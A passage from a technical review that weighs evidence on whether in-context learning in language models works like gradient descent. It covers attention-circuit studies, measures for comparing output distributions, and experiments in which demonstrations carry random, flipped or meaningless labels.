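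*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the tracing on six classification datasets with larger models, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). It measured how well each token's hidden state represents the preceding text by comparing its nearest neighbours with those produced by a sentence-encoding model. The best representation was at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "Label:". In the largest Llama, it built up over roughly the first 28 of the 80 layers. The label word represented the text poorly at first and later received a copy of the colon's representation. This is consistent with the blocking experiment, because Wang and colleagues had also cut the label words off from the colon.

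When the experimenters replaced a label with a wrong one, almost the same number of heads copied the text into the label word. An error signal should change when the label does. The copying step does not depend on whether the text and label match, so if the model computes an error at all, it does so later.

The same pattern holds in the newer Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class of a demonstration's sentence into its label token, and about ninety heads in the upper layers read it from there at the end of the query. A sentence affected the answer almost entirely through its class. Replacing it with another of the same class and length moved the log-probability gap between the two labels by only 0.08 nats, compared with 2.87 for a sentence of the other class. (A gap of 0.7 nats means that one label is about twice as probable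 as the other.)

Gao and Gao also describe a pitfall in these experiments. A common method is to copy the keys and values of certain tokens from one prompt into a run on another and measure how much of the difference in the answers carries over. When they did this for the label tokens at every layer, with two prompts that differed only in their labels, the whole difference carried over exactly. This would happen in any transformer, trained or not, because every other token starts out the same in both prompts. The full swap is therefore useful as a check on the code, but learning about the model requires restricting the swap to some layers, or to keys or values alone.

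The two stages do different jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every layer takes its own gradient step on the demonstrations. It fits a narrower version of that idea, in which the lower layers prepare the examples and some upper layers learn from them. A search for gradient steps should therefore start with the heads that attend to the label words.

### When the label route isn't enough

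All of these studies used classification. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested five other tasks, including turning verbs into the past tense and naming capitals, in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, using Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They kept only some of the connections between tokens and replaced the rest with activations from a prompt of random words. If the route through the labels were the whole mechanism, the model should still work when the only connections kept run from each demonstration's input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the final position.

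This kept at least 85% of the full accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. With ten demonstrations, Bakalova and colleagues recovered at least 90% on every task by also letting each demonstration draw on earlier ones, mostly the one just before it. These added connections are in the lower half of the network, while most of the connections that collect the results at the end of the query are in the middle and upper layers.

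This loosely parallels the two kinds of gradient descent. The flow of information resembles a full-batch step if the demonstrations contribute separately and the model then combines them, and SGD if the second demonstration's contribution depends on the first. But the connections from the demonstrations' outputs to the end of the query carried only the task. Accuracy held up when Bakalova and colleagues swapped in activations from different examples of the same task, whereas gradient steps on particular examples would normally leave some trace of which examples were used.

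Bakalova and colleagues disagree with the 2024 study about the tokens between input and output. They found that in Gemma, those tokens didn't need to carry information about the input. The earlier study set the connections through them to zero, which also removes the signal that a template is present. Bakalova and colleagues instead used activations from a random-word prompt, which keep that signal. The two studies also used different templates, so they don't consider the earlier finding refuted.

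### Where demonstrations stop mattering, and where training acts

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, tested at which layer a model no longer needs its in-context examples. They blocked all attention to the examples from a given layer upwards and measured translation quality between English and French. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, quality reached its normal level when the blocking started around layer 14 for translation into English and around layer 18 for translation into French. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, needed the examples until about layer 25.

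Blocking attention to the examples from the early layers onward left the models almost unable to translate. When the block started later, the score rose by more than 20 points over a few middle layers and then levelled off. The score is BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation. The number of examples made little difference to the layer where the score levelled off. The models still needed to attend to the sentence they were translating in much later layers, so the result is specific to the examples.

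In the regression constructions, every gradient step uses the demonstrations again. LLaMA-7B's upper half can't be taking such steps when the model translates into English, since the model does as well when those layers have no access to the examples. By then the query's hidden states carry the task, which is also the idea behind task vectors. In classification with arbitrary labels, however, Qwen3-4B's upper layers still read from the label words. A plausible reason is that a model only needs to recognise translation, which it learned in pretraining, but has to look up what "foo" means in the prompt.

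Sia and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-Neo and the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM on 800 pairs of sentences, changing one layer at a time with LoRA. Training worked best in the early to middle layers, often near the start of the range where the demonstrations had their effect. For translation into French, it worked much less well in late layers. Here gradient descent and demonstrations do act in similar layers, probably because any method of telling the model to translate has to act before the layers that produce the translation.

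The results differ when fine-tuning can change every layer. Doimo and colleagues found that demonstrations reorganise the early layers and fine-tuning mostly the late ones. They also measured the share of a question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. This share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. Five demonstrations, by contrast, had their strongest effect on Llama 3 8B at about layer 3 or 4, where the hidden states grouped the questions by subject.

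They suggest that LoRA should give the later layers more capacity, but their measurement doesn't show where the useful weight changes are. Each layer's hidden state reflects every change below it, so the states drift further apart with depth even if training alters every layer equally. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B also answered 94.8% of its training questions correctly but only 64.8% of the test questions, so some of the late change may come from memorised answers. Training one layer at a time, as Sia and colleagues did, avoids the first problem. As of October 2026, no study seems to have run both measurements on the same model and task, or repeated either layer-causal gradient descent or the Doimo comparison on newer models.

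## Comparing predictions over the whole vocabulary

The whole-model claim is about predictions, and testing predictions doesn't require deciding which layers and vectors to compare, as testing a model's internals does. Under Shen and colleagues' definition, the prompted model and the updated model must give every possible next token the same probability for every query, whereas accuracy checks only whether the top answer is right.

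### Why equal accuracy proves little

Suppose a test set has 100 messages, 80 of them offensive. Model A answers "offensive" every time. Model B recognises all 20 harmless messages but also mistakes 20 offensive ones for harmless. Both are 80% accurate, yet they give the same answer on only 60 messages. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

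Here $p_o$ is the share of queries on which the models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each model assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. Model A always uses "offensive" and Model B uses it 60% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.6, the same as $p_o$, and kappa is 0.

Narnoli and Surdeanu found something similar when they compared language models with simple classifiers trained on the same demonstrations. On a dataset of mostly offensive prompts, with 20 demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini and logistic regression were both 78% accurate, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was 79% accurate. But the classifiers tended to predict "offensive", and their answers matched the language models' less closely than they did on news topics.

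Kappa uses only the chosen labels, so a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.51 agrees fully with one that gives it 0.99. Comparing output distributions detects this difference. Shen and colleagues justify the comparison by analogy with two sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list by different steps. But different procedures could also produce the same output distribution. A clear mismatch is therefore evidence against equivalence, but a match can't prove that two models use the same procedure. Goldwaser and colleagues got an almost perfect match over the whole vocabulary by recomputing weight changes for every token, but did not conclude that the model runs such an algorithm.

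### Token overlap and overlap cosine similarity

Shen and colleagues introduced two scores for comparing output distributions. Let $T^1_K$ and $T^2_K$ be the $K$ most probable next tokens under each model, and let $O$ be the set of tokens that appear in both lists. They used $K = 10$, because the ten most probable tokens typically hold most of the probability. Token overlap is the share of tokens in common:

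$$\text{Token overlap} = \frac{|O|}{K}$$

This score gives the tenth token as much weight as the first. Overlap cosine similarity (OCS) also uses the probabilities $p^1$ and $p^2$ that the models give to the shared tokens:

$$\text{OCS} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\max(1,\; K - |O|)}}, \qquad c = \cos\!\left(p^1_O,\, p^2_O\right)$$

Here $p^1_O$ and $p^2_O$ list the two models' probabilities for the shared tokens only, so $c$ is the ordinary cosine similarity over those tokens. OCS divides $c$ by the square root of the number of mismatches, $K - |O|$. If all ten tokens match, the number of mismatches is zero, so Shen and colleagues use 1 instead.

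Suppose the cosine over the shared tokens is 0.9. Six shared tokens leave four mismatches, so the score is $0.9/\sqrt{4} = 0.45$. With eight shared tokens it is 0.64. With nine it is $0.9/\sqrt{1} = 0.9$, the same as with ten, so a single mismatch does not lower the score.

This matters because the mismatched token can be the answer itself. For example, suppose one model gives "positive" a probability of 0.91 and nine other tokens 0.01 each, while the other model gives "negative" 0.91 and the same nine tokens 0.01 each. The models share nine tokens and assign them equal probabilities, so their OCS is 1, although they give opposite answers with high confidence.

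Token overlap and OCS can also be low when two models' predictions are practically identical. Suppose both models give "positive" a probability of 0.999 and spread the remaining 0.001 over nine other tokens, none of them shared. Their token overlap is 0.1, and their OCS is 0.33 because the cosine for a single shared token is always 1 and there are nine mismatches.

Two standard measures handle both cases correctly. Total variation distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average $m$:

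$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t |p(t) - q(t)|$$

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{m(t)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_t q(t) \ln \frac{q(t)}{m(t)}, \qquad m = \frac{p + q}{2}$$

Both are 0 for identical distributions. The maximum is 1 for total variation and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for JSD.

| Measure | Opposite answers, same minor tokens | Same answer, different minor tokens |
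|---|---|---|
| Token overlap (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| OCS (1 = identical) | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Total variation (0 = identical) | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| JSD (0 = identical) | 0.63 | 0.0007 |

Tokens with tiny probabilities add almost nothing to the numerator or denominator of a cosine. For the models with opposite answers, the cosine over the whole vocabulary is about 0.001. Shen and colleagues restricted OCS to the top ten tokens because they expected the low probabilities of most tokens to make this cosine close to 1 for any two models. Using the cosine over the whole vocabulary, or either measure above, would have avoided the problem with OCS.

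### The results on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues applied token overlap, OCS and accuracy to LLaMA-7B on AGNews, CB, SST-2 and RTE, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned copies of the model on the same demonstrations and compared the copies' predictions, made without a prompt, with those of the prompted model. As a reference, they compared prompted runs that used the same demonstrations in different orders. They published the comparisons with in-context learning only as plots, which show the direction of the differences but not exact values.

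Prompted runs with shuffled demonstrations resembled each other more than they resembled any fine-tuned copy, on both token overlap and OCS. The gap was similar when fine-tuning changed only one value matrix, in either a middle or a deep layer. In-context learning was usually more accurate than fine-tuning, and its accuracy improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew.

The single-demonstration runs are the most informative because, on each dataset, at least one fine-tuned copy came close to the prompted model's accuracy. Even so, the prompted model's output distributions differed greatly from those of every copy. Adding a second demonstration typically raised the prompted model's accuracy much more than the copies'.

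However, the scores of the reference runs are inflated by overlap unrelated to learning. Shuffling leaves every word of the demonstrations in the prompt, including the label words, and a prompted model tends to give words from its prompt a higher probability. Two shuffled prompts will therefore share some top-ten tokens regardless of learning. With a single demonstration, there is only one order, so the score is always perfect. A stricter reference would replace the demonstrations with others from the same task. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) used JSD to compare the distributions produced by different sets of demonstrations. It compared only the answer options for multiple-choice tasks and a pooled list of top candidates for open-ended ones, so it did not cover the whole vocabulary either.

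### Larger models, same gap

To check whether the gap between prompting and fine-tuning depends on model size, Shen and colleagues repeated the test on AGNews with eight demonstrations and four models: GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMA-7B. The gap did not change significantly from the smallest model to the largest.

The test covered one dataset and a fivefold range of sizes, and the models also differ in their training data and design. It found no sign that the two methods converge as models grow, but this is weak evidence about models ten or a hundred times larger. Doimo and colleagues found that demonstrations and fine-tuning arranged the answers much more similarly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than in the 8-billion-parameter version. It is unknown whether predictions follow the same pattern, and as of October 2026 nobody appears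 to have repeated the output-distribution test on newer or larger models.

### Fine-tuned models also disagree with each other

The main weakness of the result is that most pairs of fine-tuned copies also had low token overlap and low OCS when Shen and colleagues compared them with one another on AGNews. One comparison was between a copy trained for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001 and one trained for 200 passes at 0.00001. The exceptions involved early checkpoints, most of which had barely changed from the original model.

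Shen and colleagues take the small overlap between fine-tuned copies as evidence that gradient descent changes a model drastically, and as another contrast with the steadier predictions of in-context learning. But it also undermines the main comparison, because low overlap with the prompted model might only mean that fine-tuning on a few examples is unstable. Settling this would require knowing whether the copies overlap more with each other than with the prompted model, and Shen and colleagues describe the overlap between copies only as "small".

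The stability comparison is also uneven because it varies the order of the demonstrations for in-context learning but the learning rate or training time for fine-tuning. When the same researchers shuffled the demonstrations for both methods, the fine-tuned copies were more stable. Prompting has no learning rate to vary, so whether in-context learning looks more stable than fine-tuning depends on what the experimenter changes.

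Part of the disagreement between copies probably comes from the training loss. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes on the label alone. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score $z_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial z_t} = p(t) - \mathbb{1}[t = y]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[t = y]$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other token. This pushes the label up until its probability is close to 1. A token with a probability of 0.0001 gets a push of only 0.0001, so the loss hardly controls how the improbable tokens rank against each other. Their ranking depends instead on side effects of the weight changes, which vary with the learning rate. A confident copy may have nine such tokens in its top ten, so two copies could give nearly the same predictions and still have a low token overlap, like the models in the right-hand column of the table.

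### Separating confidence from content

Training to convergence also makes the copy's distribution sharper than the prompted model's. Suppose the prompted model gives three tokens the scores $(2, 1, 0)$, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If fine-tuning triples the scores to $(6, 3, 0)$, the probabilities become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The total variation distance is 0.29, although the models rank the tokens identically and differ only in confidence. Dividing the copy's scores by 3 would remove the difference.

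An experimenter can choose this divisor, called the temperature, using separate queries and then report the divergence before and after the correction. The whole-model claim requires the uncorrected distributions to match. If the gap disappears after the correction, the two methods rank the tokens the same way and differ only in how concentrated their probabilities are. Any remaining gap is stronger evidence of a real difference.

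Common words such as "the" can also distort the comparison. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that pretrained models tend to give such words a high probability as the first token of an answer, while fine-tuned models usually lower it. The study rescaled the probabilities before computing a divergence, so that these words would not hide other changes. A test of equivalence should still include them, because a prompted model may also learn from its demonstrations to stop predicting "the". It is better to report one divergence for the whole vocabulary and another for the label words alone.

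The thousands of improbable tokens do not necessarily dominate a divergence over all tokens. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that similarity scores for OLMo 2 7B hardly depended on whether they were computed over the whole vocabulary or only the top 50 tokens, with correlations typically between 95% and 99%. Those scores compared one model's predictions on different test questions, so the correlation could be lower for scores that compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one.

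### A comparison with a ceiling

A better experiment would measure four divergences on the same queries:

- between the prompted model and the fine-tuned copy, which is the quantity of interest;
- between two copies fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, with different seeds or with two reasonable learning rates;
- between two prompted runs with different demonstrations from the same task;
- between the prompted model and the same model zero-shot, to see whether fine-tuning moved the copy closer to the prompted model at all.

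If the whole-model claim is true for a given recipe, the prompted model should be about as close to a fine-tuned copy as another fine-tuned copy is. The test is only useful if the copies are reasonably close to each other, so the learning rate needs tuning beforehand. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a classifier of unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds each, and tested whether their accuracies were equal to within two percentage points. At the original learning rates the result was inconclusive. With rates selected on validation data, the accuracies were 84.45% and 84.07%, which counted as equivalent, and the standard deviation between seeds for one of the methods fell from 1.99 points to 0.65. Setting such a margin in advance is a good idea for divergences too, because failing to find a difference does not show that two models are the same.

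The copy should also have the same accuracy or loss as the prompted model. Instead of training the copy on more examples, an experimenter could weaken the prompted model by giving it fewer demonstrations than the copy was trained on, and report that as a separate comparison.

The comparison should include an estimate of how closely any fixed change to the weights could reproduce the prompt's effect. One could train a copy of the model, without the prompt, to imitate the prompted model's probabilities on many unlabelled queries, then measure the remaining divergence on new queries. If that divergence is large, there may be no fixed set of weights that matches the prompt, and the failure of gradient descent on the demonstrations is weak evidence against gradient descent in particular. If it is small, weights that closely match the prompt exist, but training on the demonstrations did not produce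 them.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains models in this way. The copy generates its own answers, and training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t q(t) \ln \frac{q(t)}{p(t)}$, where $q$ is the copy's distribution and $p$ is that of the model with the context. This measure encourages the copy to concentrate on tokens probable with the context and ignore the rest. If $p$ gives two tokens 0.5 each and the copy gives all its probability to one of them, the reverse KL divergence is only 0.69. Swapping $p$ and $q$ makes it infinite. A ceiling for the whole vocabulary should therefore use the swapped version, or JSD, for both training and measurement.

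Interpreting the size of a divergence also requires a reference point. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text. The median was 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. These figures are for running text, so they can't be applied directly to the single token after "Sentiment:". The zero-shot comparison in the list above gives an equivalent scale for one task.

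### The closest recent studies

The equation that defines equivalence can also serve as a training goal. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, trained Llama 3.2 1B so that one gradient step on a text would have the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. The training reduced the KL divergence between the original model's prompted predictions and the updated model's predictions without the prompt. They also tried training towards the correct answers, which gave very similar results and produced these accuracies, in per cent:

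| Method | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| One gradient step, before the special training | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| One gradient step, after the special training | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| One low-rank gradient step, after the special training | 72.0 | 38.3 |

SQuAD contains questions about a passage, and the WikiText task is to predict how a passage continues. One gradient step on the ordinary model fell far short of reproducing the prompt's effect, even at a learning rate chosen because it worked well. Special training, on about 82,000 examples for SQuAD and 344,000 for WikiText, closed roughly a quarter to two thirds of the gap. So weights for which a gradient step resembles prompting may exist, as the existence claim suggests, but pretraining on text had not produced them in this model. The prompts contained passages rather than demonstrations of a task, and Zhang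 and colleagues reported accuracies rather than the remaining divergence.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* comes closest to including a fine-tuning ceiling. It covers 18 models and 17 tasks, but it compares hidden states and accuracy gains instead of output distributions. Two separately trained adapters, LoRA and a single learned vector per layer, changed the hidden states in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights. The average change in hidden states from demonstrations was nearly orthogonal to LoRA's, although the overall changes became more alike in later layers. The average change also accounted for less of the accuracy gain from demonstrations than of the gain from LoRA, so the effect of demonstrations depended more on the query.

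This is better evidence of a difference than the low overlap scores on LLaMA-7B, because separately trained adapters agreed with each other. But the agreement was between two specific kinds of adapter, and directions in hidden states do not determine predictions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have used a divergence over the whole vocabulary, with a fine-tuning ceiling, to compare a prompted model with equally accurate fine-tuned copies.

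## Giving the demonstrations wrong labels

Most of the tests so far used correct labels, so two methods could agree because both were often right. Wrong labels help show whether a model learns from its demonstrations or could already answer without them. Gradient descent should fit the demonstrations' labels even when they are wrong. In the one-weight model, a step on the demonstration $x = 2$, $y = 6$ moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. With the label $-6$, the gradient is $2 \times 2 \times (2 + 6) = 32$, and a step with the same learning rate moves the weight from 1 to $-0.6$.

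Experimenters change the labels in three main ways:

| Labels | "The film is a delight" | "The plot goes nowhere" | A model that follows the labels will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | classify correctly |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | drift towards guessing |
| Flipped | negative | positive | give the opposite answers |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | learn what "foo" and "bar" stand for |

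### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores usually fell by no more than 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues took these results to suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

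That conclusion would rule out gradient descent on the demonstrations, but the averages make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. With standard prompting, three of the models were often no better than guessing on classification even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. The drop also varied by dataset, reaching nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news.

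*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probability that LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon models gave to the correct label on nine tasks, at every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt. Random labels lowered this probability in almost every case where correct labels had worked better than guessing, and on all nine tasks for Llama 2 70B. The drop grew with the number of demonstrations but was often hard to see in the accuracy.

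### How demonstrations help without teaching a mapping

Random labels still leave a lot of useful information in the prompt. Min and colleagues removed it piece by piece:

- Replacing the demonstrations' texts with sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with standard prompting.
- Showing only the texts, or only the labels, was about as bad as showing no demonstrations, or worse.

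The demonstrations therefore give the model the topic, the possible answers and the format. That may be enough for a model that learned in pretraining which reviews are favourable.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint from October 2026, express this as an equation. They measure the gain from a context as the average number of bits it saves in predicting the answer $Q$, that is, $\log_2$ of the probability with the context divided by the probability without it:

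$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q; Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \text{decoding loss}$$

$Z$ is the memory the model builds from the context, and $I(Q; Z)$ is the information $Z$ contains about the answer. The second term, the prior repair, is the distance between the true distribution of answers and the model's prediction $p_0$ without the context. The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from $Z$. A context with no information about the answer can still produce a gain of up to the size of the prior repair, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why random labels help.

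Suppose a model without demonstrations gives "positive" a probability of 0.2 for a favourable review and puts most of the rest on words that aren't labels. The correct answer is always "positive", so the prior repair is $\log_2(1/0.2) = 2.32$ bits. If demonstrations with random labels raise the probability to 0.6, the gain is 1.58 bits and the decoding loss is the remaining 0.74 bits. If correct labels raise it to 0.9, the gain is 2.17 bits and the loss is 0.15 bits.

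The stored information is zero in both cases because, on a single fixed task, experimenters draw the demonstrations independently of the query, so even correct demonstrations carry no information, in this technical sense, about the query's label. The advantage of correct labels appears only as a smaller decoding loss. The equation therefore explains why random labels can help, but on a dataset such as SST-2 it does not distinguish recognising a task from learning one. It also holds for any model, and for fine-tuning as well as prompting, so it can't show whether a forward pass takes gradient steps.

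### Recognising a task and learning a new one

The first term can become greater than zero if the meaning of the labels changes from prompt to prompt. If "foo" means "positive" in half the prompts and "negative" in the other half, only the demonstrations can provide the one bit of information needed to tell which meaning applies.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used this design to separate task recognition from task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the demonstrations and applying what the model learned in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They measured recognition with random labels, and learning with numbers, letters or symbols as labels. Even "0" was biased towards "negative", so they assigned the symbols to the classes again for each prompt.

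They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 0.35 to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points better than guessing. Accuracy with meaningless labels rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones.

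Random labels are an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model that learns from labels will also learn from the wrong ones. If performance stays flat as models get larger, the larger models could still be better at recognition but also more harmed by the noise. Pan and colleagues also don't establish how a model learns a new mapping, which could be by implicit gradient descent or by matching the pattern to concepts from pretraining.

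Kossen and colleagues gave models a task they could not already know, which was to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message. Every model except one small Falcon model did better than guessing, so pretrained models can learn a new mapping from a prompt, contrary to the strict reading of Min and colleagues. Recognizing a known task and learning a new one may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning.

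### Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to answer against the ordinary meaning of the words. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested them with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped labels should score below 50% on a two-class task. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was about 84% of the drop from a full reversal. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, did not fall below chance.

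Training after pretraining also changed the result. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the versions trained to follow instructions did not fall below chance. The instruction-trained models were better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", though, with a lead of 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones. The instruction-tuning result is compatible with gradient descent, since stronger initial associations are harder to reverse. But how much a model follows its demonstrations depends on its training data.

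Kossen and colleagues found that models partly learned flipped labels, and they dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that small models ignore them. But the models remained much less certain than with correct labels, and this gap levelled off as the prompt filled up. Instructions explaining the flip helped only when there were few demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that demonstrations can't fully overcome pretraining, though they could not test longer prompts.

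They also switched the labels from correct to flipped, or from flipped to correct, halfway through a prompt. The models' predictions favoured whichever mapping came last. This again rules out full-batch gradient descent, but not SGD, which also gives recent examples more influence.

Two studies from 2025 tested small models and seem to disagree. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave flipped labels to eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. The rate of correct answers under the flipped meanings was exactly zero across all 64 combinations of model and task. This is strange because random errors alone should produce some such answers, so the definition of the rate may matter. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, all the models improved on flipped labels as demonstrations were added, including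 two with about 1.2 billion parameters. But improvement is a weaker standard, since a model that rises from 20% to 45% on flipped labels has improved without overturning the usual meanings.

That second study included state-space models, which process text without attention. They also learned the flipped labels, so following labels doesn't require the attention mechanism that Dai and colleagues based their argument on. None of these 2025 models is close in size to the leading systems of 2026.

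### A small step from a strong start

A defender of the gradient descent account can reply that pretraining already taught the model to separate good reviews from bad ones. One small gradient step on a few wrong labels would not undo that, so accuracy should drop only slightly if the model learns in-context by gradient descent.

The reply is sound as far as it goes. Take a favourable review for which the model gives "positive" 0.2, "negative" 0.1 and all other words together 0.7. Treat the other words as one token, and take one step with a learning rate of 1 directly on the scores, using the average cross-entropy gradient for demonstrations similar to the query. The new probabilities are:

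| Labels on similar demonstrations | "positive" | "negative" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Random (half of each) | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Flipped | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Every version makes the other words less likely, because no demonstration uses them as a label. Gradient descent can therefore also teach the model which labels are possible without teaching it which inputs they go with. With random labels, "positive" stays ahead and accuracy does not change. At half the learning rate, "positive" stays ahead even when the labels are flipped.

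But the same step size also has to explain the other results. Suppose a model already restricts its answers to the two labels and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. The gradient on each label's score then has size 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a wrong one. A step too small for wrong labels to matter is therefore also too small for correct labels to improve the choice between the two. This could describe the small models that Min and colleagues tested, which mainly learned the format from the demonstrations. But text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers, so a defender of the gradient descent hypothesis needs a larger step there.

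To test the reply, an experimenter would set the fine-tuning recipe using correct labels only, choosing the learning rate so that the fine-tuned copy improves as much as the prompted model. They would then use the same recipe on random, flipped and meaningless labels. If a small step explains the prompted model's resistance to wrong labels, the copy should be equally resistant and should still learn "foo" and "bar" as fast as the prompted model does.

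### Fine-tuning on the same wrong labels

A fine-tuning control on the same wrong labels does exist. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, used the same 16 examples as demonstrations and for fine-tuning, and made between none and all of the labels wrong. These are the average scores (macro-F1, which weights every class equally) on six classification datasets:

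| Model | Fine-tuned, correct labels | Fine-tuned, all wrong | Prompted, correct labels | Prompted, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large (0.8B) | 47.1 | 28.9 | 37.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 45.6 | 28.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-J (6.7B) | 44.8 | 25.4 | 47.3 | 29.4 |

In the two smaller models, wrong labels hurt fine-tuning about twice as much as in-context learning, as measured by the slope of a line fitted to the scores. In GPT-J, the two slopes were almost the same ($-0.198$ and $-0.187$). Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels than fine-tuning, but the result for GPT-J hardly supports a general difference.

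Similar slopes don't show that the methods are equivalent either. On the two-class datasets, both methods scored only 46 to 54 with correct labels, so neither had learned much. On datasets with more classes, GPT-J's score fell from 42.4 to 12.4 with fine-tuning and from 40.6 to 20.9 with prompting, a clear difference. The researchers also chose the fine-tuning settings by a search on each dataset and did not keep the step size small, so their control doesn't test the defender's reply.

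Flipped labels can be hard to learn through fine-tuning as well as through prompting. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Gemma 2 models trained on a navigation task with "Yes" and "No" swapped did significantly better when every example came with an instruction explaining the swap.

Even a close match under all four kinds of labels would not rule out a lookup that averages the labels of similar demonstrations. Such a lookup also follows flipped and meaningless labels, and Gao and Gao's evidence from Qwen3-4B favours a lookup. Under gradient descent, however, a demonstration's influence depends on how wrong the model was about it. An experimenter could choose two reviews that the model rates "positive" with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and label them "negative" one at a time. For a step on the scores, gradient descent predicts influences in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6,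 or 0.1 to 0.4 if the reviews are labelled "positive" instead. A plain lookup predicts equal influence for equally similar reviews. Repeating the measurement on the fine-tuned copy would show whether the predicted ratios hold in a real network.

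## Comparing what each way of learning generalises to

Wrong labels change the answers a model should give, but the queries still have the same form as the demonstrations. A prompted model and a fine-tuned one can also be compared on questions that their shared data answer only indirectly. Suppose one model is prompted with a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the other is fine-tuned on that sentence. Both are then asked who directed the film. The question starts with the film, whereas the sentence starts with the name. If reading the sentence in a prompt amounts to a gradient step on it, both models should answer equally well.

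Shen and colleagues define equivalence only for queries from the same task, so a defender of the whole-model claim could exclude questions from other tasks. That would weaken the claim considerably, since updating the model's weights can affect its answers to any question.

### How to run the comparison
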